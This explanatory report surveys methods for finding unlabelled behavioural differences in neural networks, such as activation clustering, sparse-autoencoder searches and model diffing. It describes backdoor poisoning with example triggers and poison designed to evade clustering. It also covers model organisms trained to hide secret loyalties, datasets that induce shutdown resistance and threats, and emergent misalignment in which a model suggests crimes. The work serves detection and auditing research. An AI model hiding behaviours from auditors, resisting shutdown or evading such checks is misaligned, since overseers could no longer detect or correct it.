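# Finding behavioural differences inside neural networks without specifying them in advance

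## What does it mean to find a difference that nobody specified?

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it to predict enormous amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can turn a general text predictor into an assistant or a coding tool. Because its behaviour comes from training rather than a specification, a model can do things that its developers neither intended nor noticed. It may respond quite differently in different contexts, or pick up a new habit during fine-tuning.

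The standard way to look for behavioural differences is an evaluation, which is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation for flattery measures only flattery, so its score may not change if fine-tuning has instead left the model talking as though it lived in the nineteenth century. A classifier trained on labelled examples has the same limit, because someone had to choose the labels. One family of methods tries to get around this by searching a network's internal activity for unlabelled differences and working out what they mean afterwards.

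Searching for unspecified differences matters less if a careful reader of the training data can foresee its effects, because that reader can write the right evaluation. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can do this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They picked eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. For each one, they ran automated searches for fine-tuning datasets of about 150 prompts and responses that would produce the behaviour in a small model while looking like ordinary training data and giving a reader no hint of the effect. Language models did the judging. A stronger judge that the search had not used then rescored the results, and 6,575 of 9,119 candidate datasets still raised the target behaviour above its normal rate. One of them consists of everyday questions unrelated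 to distress, yet the model trained on it answers criticism with repetitive apologies.

Ye and colleagues then gave 64 of these datasets to 25 machine-learning researchers, who read examples and predicted which of the eight behaviours the training would produce. Four failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions and were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Guessing scored that high because many datasets induced several behaviours, and Ye and colleagues decided after the study to count any of them as correct. Under the original scoring, which counted only the target behaviour, the researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

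A frontier language model scored 86% on the same datasets, which is less impressive than it sounds because 67% of the study's datasets induced the same behaviour, "resisting shutdown". The model named the target behaviour in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown". Always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, more than the human experts did.

The 63% is not a figure for ordinary training data, because the search favoured datasets that are hard to read. The effects were also often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. But the participants could choose from a list of eight behaviours, which a developer would not have. The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. A business-skills dataset made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and this was discovered only after deployment.

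### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to land near one another in this space.

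Much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea's prominence to a regularity that researchers noticed in 2013 in the vectors that language models assign to words:

$$\text{king} - \text{queen} \approx \text{man} - \text{woman}$$

If this holds, adding one fixed vector to the point for "king" gives a point near "queen", and adding the same vector to the point for "man" gives a point near "woman". The direction of that vector represents gender, and how far an activation lies along it indicates how strongly the concept is present.

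The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept this way, is wrong. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in at least two models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also describes the strong version as almost certainly false, but concludes that directions approximate enough concepts well to justify continuing to use linear tools. Many of the search methods look for directions, so they could miss or break up a difference that has some other shape.

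Finding a direction is easy when the data is already labelled. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations that people have sorted in advance, say into true and false statements, and in the simplest case it amounts to a single direction. Its weakness is that it depends on the labels people choose, so it can miss information that the network holds under a description nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the same pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99%.

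A probe only measures activations, so it can't show whether a direction affects the model's output. To test that, researchers use steering. They add the direction to the model's activations while it runs and watch how the output changes. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers strengthened a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model brought up the bridge more often in its answers.

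Unsupervised search begins without labels. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and a strength on each input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the concept is an output of this kind of search, whereas a probe needs it as an input. A concept can be "unknown" in this sense and still be familiar to the researcher, who may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on.

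Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain the mixed results of SAEs. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE latents did not outperform classifiers built directly on the activations, and plain prompting steered a model towards a chosen concept better than an SAE did. In both cases, the concept was given in advance. Prompting and probing help much less when the task is to list concepts that nobody has named yet. This explanation seems right, but a method that is good at listing concepts may still miss the behaviour an auditor needs to find.

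### What the methods compare

Some methods compare a single model's activations on different inputs. They may cluster the activations, or look for SAE latents that are active on only some inputs, in the hope that the resulting groups correspond to different ways of behaving.

Model diffing compares two models, typically the same one before and after fine-tuning, by running both on the same text and looking for anything present in only one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare it to version-control software, which shows which lines of code have changed so that a programmer doesn't have to reread everything. They want it to catch "unknown unknowns", and suggest that it could in principle have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release.

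Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with a trusted set of inputs, on which people accept the model's behaviour as normal. It flags any new input that the model processes in an unusual way, without anyone specifying in advance what the unusual processing would look like.

Whichever comparison a method makes, an ordinary model comes with no answer key. If a search turns up nothing, there may have been nothing to find. Researchers therefore build model organisms, models that they deliberately train to have a known odd behaviour, and check whether a method recovers it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 of them, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used the two usual recipes:

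- **Example conversations.** Another language model, told to play an assistant with the behaviour, produces transcripts of itself doing so, and the target model trains on them. Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 such transcripts per behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model normal the rest of the time.
- **Documents that describe the behaviour.** The target never sees a demonstration. It trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations of a fictitious model, "PRISM-4", in which testers observed the behaviour. When a prompt then tells the target that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as described.

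Many of the resulting models readily admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. Models trained on documents were also easier to audit than models trained on conversations, so a method's success on one kind is weak evidence about how well it works on the other.

### Four steps from a pattern to a behaviour

Search methods return patterns, and a pattern is cheap. Clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data have any, and an SAE always returns a dictionary. Before a pattern counts as a difference in behaviour, four things need to happen:

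1. The method proposes a candidate, such as a cluster, a latent or a flagged input.
2. Somebody, or more often a language model, gives it a name.
3. An intervention shows that it affects the model's output.
4. The model's ordinary behaviour, with no intervention, turns out to differ in the way the name suggests.

Published results often stop partway down this list.

Naming is automated because a dictionary can hold millions of latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run a large sample of text through the model and record where each latent is active. They then show a second language model 40 short passages on which the latent is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it what the passages have in common. To score the proposed name, they give it to a language model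 and measure how accurately that model distinguishes passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. They estimate that naming a million latents costs about $200.

The scores deserve some suspicion. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored scoring runs for 500 latents of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in which the scorer judged whether marked tokens fitted the name. The software had cropped most of the positive passages so that the most active token was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the name and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the name. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counted them, regardless of position, still reached 0.969. A high score on this flawed test data is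 therefore poor evidence that a name is right. The names do carry some information, however. On natural passages without the centring cue, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the real name and at 0.013 when it had a shuffled one.

Even a good name describes when a latent is active, not what it does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Google's Gemma-2-9B. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A standard statistical ranking identified 39 latents as relevant to the task. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, but their general argument does not depend on it.

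The argument runs as follows. Write $H$ for the activation and $F(H)$ for some output, such as the log-probability of an answer. An intervention changes $H$ by an amount $\Delta(H)$, and its effect, to a first approximation, is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right],$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ gives the output's sensitivity to a small push in each direction, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. Watching the model on ordinary prompts reveals $F$ only at the activations those prompts produce. Now take a direction $\zeta$ along which those activations never vary, and any one observed activation $x_1$. The function $F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1)$ agrees with $F$ at every observed point, so every correlation computed from the observations comes out the same. But if the intervention pushes along $\zeta$ on average, its effect under the two functions is different,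 and by choosing $\zeta$ one can make the difference as large as one likes, in either direction. So correlations alone cannot settle the size of the effect, or even its sign.

In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside the range of variation they had observed. This is unsurprising because their groups contained at most eleven prompts each, but small samples are also common in practice. Anyone who has the model can easily address this by computing the gradient or intervening directly. When switching off a latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a fitted probe.

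Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A search that keeps only latents whose activating text is easy to describe would discard it. Interventions can also be unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes from earlier work that the effect of steering can vary between prompts and sometimes goes against the intended direction.

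Steering can push a model into a state it would never reach unaided, so ordinary behaviour needs its own check. If adding a direction makes a model rant, this shows that the direction can produce ranting, but not whether the model ever rants at a user without it. Checking this requires sampling answers without any intervention and counting how often the behaviour appears. Ye and colleagues applied a version of this check to their datasets, counting a side effect only if the fine-tuned model showed the behaviour more often than the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model's rate.

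### How unsupervised is unsupervised?

People still make choices in all of these methods, so they are unsupervised only to a degree. The first choice is which text to give the model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons (individual numbers in the activation) in BERT, a Google language model. On questions from the website Quora, one neuron appeared to stand for the meanings of songs. The same neuron's top sentences were about dated historical events on Wikipedia passages, and about people taking out documents and walkie-talkies on novels. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also found patterns for random directions about as often as for real neurons (82% and 80% of cases, respectively), so a coherent set of examples is weak evidence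 that a direction has a particular meaning.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a related problem with SAE latents: those with the best naming scores on one body of text can overlap with the best on another at close to the rate of chance. Some of this variation may be real, because a latent for legal prose would not be expected to activate on computer code. Either way, a search is unlikely to propose a behaviour that the chosen text never triggers.

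Naming requires further choices. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects that written explanations add prompts and settings that are likely to affect the results. Paulo and colleagues found such an effect when they varied the examples shown to the naming model. The names were precise but too narrow when it saw only the strongest examples, and some were too vague to be useful when the examples were sampled evenly across all strengths.

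Somebody then has to decide which candidates deserve attention. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the latents their method assigned to only one of two models captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. They picked out latents whose automated names sounded concerning, and tested those by steering and further evaluation. Earlier research had led them to expect the political latents they found this way, but not the one that controls refusals over copyright in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Both findings still depended on a judgement about which names sounded concerning, which would have excluded any difference with an innocuous name.

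## Can clustering activations reveal separate modes of behaviour?

Clustering is the simplest way to search a single network for differences that nobody has labelled. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record one activation for each, usually from a single layer. For a longer text, researchers average the activations of its tokens or keep only the last one.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions, because distances are less informative in a space with thousands of them. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers typically keep between 10 and 100 of these directions.
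3. Run a clustering algorithm on the reduced points.
4. Read examples from each cluster and try to work out what they have in common.

The most common algorithm for the third step is k-means. The researcher chooses a number of clusters $k$, and the algorithm looks for the groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of the points in group $C_j$. In practice, it starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

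### The largest variation wins

The formula contains only distances between activations and no term for the model's behaviour, which causes problems even in a very simple case.

Suppose a model answers in English or French, and its answers are either candid or evasive, with all four combinations equally common. Each answer's activation is a point whose position is +5 or −5 on one axis, depending on language, and +1 or −1 on another, depending on candour. An auditor who wants to find the evasive answers runs k-means with two clusters. Splitting by language puts the centres at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), which leaves each point at a squared distance of 1 from its centre. Splitting by candour puts them at (0, 1) and (0, −1), which leaves each point at a squared distance of 25. The best solution is therefore to split by language, which divides the evasive answers equally between the two clusters.

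PCA has the same bias. Language accounts for 25/26 (96%) of the variance here, so an auditor who kept only the first component would delete the evasiveness before clustering began. Rerunning k-means doesn't help either. With some initial centres, it can stop at the split by candour, because every point in that split is already nearest to its own centre. But the standard practice is to run k-means several times and keep the result with the smallest total distance, which would discard the split the auditor wanted.

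Asking for four clusters would solve this example, but a real model's activations also vary with many other things, such as topic, length and format, and nobody knows how many clusters would be enough. Rescaling the axes to equal variance would only make the two splits equally good, and in a real network it would also magnify thousands of directions that contain mostly noise. It works better to subtract the average English activation from the English points and the average French activation from the French points, which leaves only the variation in candour. This requires the auditor to know that language is a distraction, or at least to have a label for it.

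### Finding poisoned training examples

Clustering had an early success on a problem where such a label was available. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds altered examples to a network's training data so that a chosen trigger will later control its output. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary tests miss the attack. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that the network gives poisoned and legitimate examples the same answer for different reasons, and that this difference should be visible in the activations.

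"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" (Chen et al., 2018) tests clustering on three small classifiers with backdoors planted through poisoned training data. In the first, images of handwritten digits with a few inverted pixels in the corner were labelled as the next digit up. In the second, stop signs with a sticker were labelled "speed limit". In the third, positive film reviews ending in the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" were labelled "negative". After training, the method records the activations of each network's last hidden layer and runs k-means with two clusters on each class separately. With 10% of the digits poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on the raw pixels reached 58.6%, so the difference was much clearer in the network's activations than in the images themselves.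 Accuracy on the traffic signs and the reviews was 100%.

Handling one class at a time removes variation between classes, which is probably the largest source of variation, much as subtracting the language averages does in the example above. Chen and colleagues worried that variation within a class might still interfere, so they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy. Their explanation is that training forced the network to distinguish a 5 from a 7, but not a 7 from an 8, since those shared a label. If this is right, the method worked so well partly because each poisoned example resembled a class that the network already had to recognise. A language model's evasive answers may not resemble any category that its training forced it to recognise.

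K-means also returns two clusters for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to tell whether a split meant anything. They tried three:

- **Relative size.** Poisoned classes split into a small cluster and a large one, in proportion to the amount of poison. Clean classes usually split more evenly, although some divided 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** This compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one, and is higher when the clusters are well separated. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09.
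- **Retraining.** They removed a cluster, trained a new network without it, and asked the new network to classify the removed examples. For the digit 0, the new network gave 96% of a removed clean cluster its original label, compared with 1% of a removed poisoned cluster, most of which it assigned to the digit that the images really showed.

Retraining worked best, and it's the only one of the three that tests behaviour rather than the shape of the clusters.

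A closely related method skips the clustering. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the activations $R(x_i)$ of all the examples in one class, subtract their mean $\bar{R}$, and find the direction $v$ of greatest variation, which is the first principal component. Each example then gets an outlier score,

$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \right)^2,$$

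and they delete the highest-scoring examples and retrain. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 images per class, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst, it left 57 of 250, but the attack still collapsed after retraining. The share of trigger-bearing aeroplanes that the network called birds fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

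Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which this has to work. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples be poisoned, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the mean activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The score separates the groups, up to a small error, if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

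The guarantee requires the mean of the unusual examples to lie about 11σ from the ordinary mean when they make up 5% of the data, and about 24σ when they make up 1%. The constants are loose, and the method often succeeds with a smaller gap. But the formula shows why rare behaviour is hard to find this way, and why unrelated variation makes it harder. If language alone gives the activations a standard deviation of 5, the guarantee for a 5% subgroup requires a gap of about 55.

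Later work found cases where the separation disappears. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean examples no longer separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) is more relevant to unspecified differences because it studies triggers that arise in networks nobody has attacked. Silhouette scores could not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that also contained these triggers, and many of the clean sets scored higher. Spectral signatures are still used, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of computer code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for an attack to succeed every time.

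Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can detect backdoors without assuming something about how they differ from other patterns in the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in a training set without changing any labels, and the resulting network tended to classify photographs containing hats as cats. Hats also appear in ordinary photographs, so nothing in the data marks them as a trigger. Clustering relies on backdoored examples forming a separate group in activation space, and an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't.

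### The same problem in a search for truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used unsupervised search on a language model's activations to try to find what the model represents as true. The method had to work even when the model's answers were false and people could not check them, so it could not rely on labels. They instead used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and they expected few other features of a model's activations to be logically consistent in this way.

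Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first kind of text and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate. It then trains a probe $p$, which turns an activation into a probability of being true, to minimise the average over all pairs of

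$$\left[ p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-)) \right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. The method doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, so they labelled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy.

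In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the consistency condition doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. So a probe that only reports whether the number of letters is even achieves a perfect score. The theorem only shows that such probes exist, and a simple probe may be unable to compute most such properties. But the loss still gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth, and the result depends on which property is easiest to find in the activations.

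Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added a sentence to each saying that someone called Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods recovered the review's sentiment when this sentence was absent, but contrast-consistent search, PCA and k-means all recovered Alice's opinion when it was present. In a cruder version, each prompt ended in a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". PCA and k-means separated the prompts by this word, as did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starts, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

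The effect was weaker in less contrived settings. In a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompt only showed that Alice always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism, without stating her answer. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct one. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the "Alice" probes may not represent her opinion, because a feature that registers whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice would give the same results.

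Burns had already given one possible reply in 2022, that a model has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many groups of people.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a technical fix, which amounts to subtracting the language averages in the earlier example without having a label for language. The method averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between the "yes" and "no" versions and keeps what they share. It then clusters these averages and normalises within each cluster. With the film reviews, the averages should separate by Alice's stated opinion. Within a cluster, the texts ending in "positive" either all agree with her or all disagree,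 so subtracting the mean removes the agreement and leaves the sentiment of the review. This is a sensible fix for prominent, explicit distractions, but it isn't clear how it would help with the companies, where Alice's answer is simply the opposite of the truth and subtracting a mean leaves both possibilities in place.

### Clustering reasoning steps and mechanisms

More recent work applies the same tools to larger language models and more complicated behaviour. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how GPT-OSS-20B makes decisions in a small maze, where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model reasons in writing before each move. They forced it to choose a move immediately at many points in this reasoning, to find when its preferred move stopped changing. This point, which they call commitment, typically came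 about halfway through the reasoning.

They also wanted to know whether the model's internal state changed at commitment. They averaged the activations over each of 153,622 sentences of reasoning, sampled 25,000 of these averages, reduced them from 2,880 dimensions to 100, and ran k-means with 12 clusters. Another procedure had sorted the sentences into four categories by what the model was doing, such as reading the maze or working out a move. The clusters corresponded poorly to these categories, with a normalised mutual information of 0.131, where 0 means two groupings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

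The score of 0.131 understates how well the clusters match the categories, partly because there are 12 clusters and only four categories. Under a common version of the measure, splitting each of four equal categories into three equal clusters would score only about 0.72. The categories were also unreliable, because GPT-OSS-20B had assigned them itself. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 32% of the sentences it had labelled as checking its own work belonged in that category. Still, 0.131 is low, so Okcu and colleagues are sensible to refer to the clusters by number instead of naming them.

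The sentences also may not form clusters at all. When the researchers tried HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves the points between them unassigned, it classified 77.1% of the sentences as noise. K-means assigns every sentence to a group, so some of its 12 groups may be arbitrary divisions of a continuum.

One cluster, however, was associated with the model's behaviour. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences where the model committed to a move, compared with 5.9% of sentences from the same decisions at similar positions in the text. It was also 1.64 times as common as expected where the preferred move changed, whether for better or worse. This suggests that the cluster reflects a state that accompanies changes of mind in general, rather than one that detects mistakes.

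Researchers can change the data they cluster rather than the clustering algorithm. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes prompts by the strengths of sparse-autoencoder latents, connects each prompt to its nearest neighbours, and looks for densely connected groups in the resulting graph. In Google's Gemma-2 models, this recovered the language of the prompts more reliably than standard clustering did. Language is easy to check, but it's also the kind of large, obvious variation that any clustering method should find first. Later stages of the system compare groups of prompts that often come with rough labels, so success there is weaker evidence that the system can search without labels.

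*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) clusters inputs by how the model processes them. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually assume that each task has one circuit, and they check this by disabling everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The paper shows that this check can't detect a mixture of mechanisms. On a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object was in which box, the standard procedure returned one circuit that preserved 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone failed completely on the box questions, so the circuit from the mixed dataset probably combined two mechanisms.

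Their alternative is to estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each input and keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. They then reduce these sets to 20 dimensions with PCA and cluster the inputs with k-means. When the data mixed two tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task. They also compared 136 pairs of variants within single tasks, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, which is the best evidence that the model was using different mechanisms. Clustering separated the variants in all seven, although they had set the number of clusters to match the number of variants. As a control, they divided the same examples at random and found a circuit for each random group. Circuits from the real clusters clearly specialised in different variants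 in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for circuits from the random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, show particularly clearly that the results of clustering depend on what is clustered. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped its predictions by how the error on each one fell during training. These groups corresponded to the position of the digit in the answer. They then divided each fall in error into contributions from different directions of change in the model's weights, and clustered those. The new groups also picked out carrying, the step in which a digit moves over to the next column, which the model had learned but the first clustering had not revealed.

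### A discovery or an artefact?

A cluster that matches no existing label, such as cluster 10, could reflect a behaviour that nobody has named yet, or it could be a by-product of sentence length, vocabulary or the choice of 12 clusters. A poor match with human categories doesn't show which, because an unsupervised search should be able to find categories that people don't already have.

The usual evidence that clusters are separate modes of behaviour is that they are stable, but this evidence is weak. A cluster that reappears with new random starts and new samples probably reflects something in the activations, but that need not be a difference in behaviour. In the English and French example, every well-run analysis would reproduce the split by language, and we would still learn nothing about evasiveness from it. A coherent set of examples is not much better evidence, since Bolukbasi and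 colleagues found coherent sets even for random directions.

A more convincing test would fix the clusters on one set of inputs, assign new inputs to them, and check whether cluster membership predicts a separately measured property of the model's output. Membership has to predict that property better than random groups of the same size do, the control that Rai and colleagues used. It also has to do better than clusters made from the inputs alone, as Chen and colleagues did with raw pixels, because otherwise there was no need to look inside the network. Finally, an intervention should change the behaviour in the predicted way.

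Cluster 10 is partial evidence of a separate mode of behaviour. It is associated with changes in the model's preferred move, which the researchers measured independently of the clusters, and the association remains after controlling for position in the text. But the cluster could still consist of sentences that compare one move with another, which a search for the words "left" and "right" might find just as well. There is also no causal evidence. Okcu and colleagues tried to steer the model's choice of move, but they used a direction associated with particular moves rather than the clusters. It produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction.

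A cluster that passed all of these tests would reflect a real difference in behaviour, but not necessarily an important one. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an unpoisoned image classifier label it "tennis ball" regardless of what else it shows. The tennis ball works just like a planted trigger. Whether this is a flaw depends on what people want the classifier to do, and its activations contain no information about that.

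## Can searching sparse-autoencoder latents turn up behaviours nobody was looking for?

Clustering assigns each activation to a single group, which the largest source of variation tends to determine. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead represents an activation as a sum of several latents. One latent can activate when an answer is in French and another when it is evasive, and an auditor can examine each separately.

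An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $f$ of latent strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths. The simplest version, as set out in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each column of $W_d$ is one latent's direction, which makes $\hat{h}$ a sum of directions weighted by strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

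$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, an L1 penalty, raises the loss when latents are active, so the SAE uses only a few of them. Penalising the number of active latents would match the goal better, but that number changes in jumps, and gradient-based training requires a smooth function.

The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly latents are active. Suppose an activation is a single latent's direction, of length one, multiplied by a true strength $s$. The SAE then chooses its estimate $f$ to minimise $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the solution is $f = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. A top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. But if $k$ is 64, the 65th strongest latent on a token counts as absent.

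The dictionary usually contains many more latents than the activation has numbers because of the superposition hypothesis, which Anthropic researchers summarise in an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A space with thousands of dimensions can fit far more directions than that, all almost at right angles to one another, and networks may use them to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Even a plane can hold three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart, as long as only one is present at a time. If all three are present in equal strength, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is also why the autoencoder rebuilds each activation from only a few latents.

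The SAE's training loss doesn't measure behaviour, which limits what a search can find. The SAE learns to rebuild activations accurately on average, so a concept that is rare in its training text contributes little to the loss and may never get a latent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents. It also cites research on absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a latent for snakes already carries that information. An auditor couldn't detect this exception from the general latent's label.

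### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

To search a dictionary, researchers compare each latent's average strength on two sets of activations. For a model before and after fine-tuning, the change in latent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

where each bar is an average over all the tokens. The researchers sort the latents by $\Delta_i$, read the text that activates the top ones, and test those latents by steering.

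The best-known search of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, so the harm didn't depend on the training data looking malicious.

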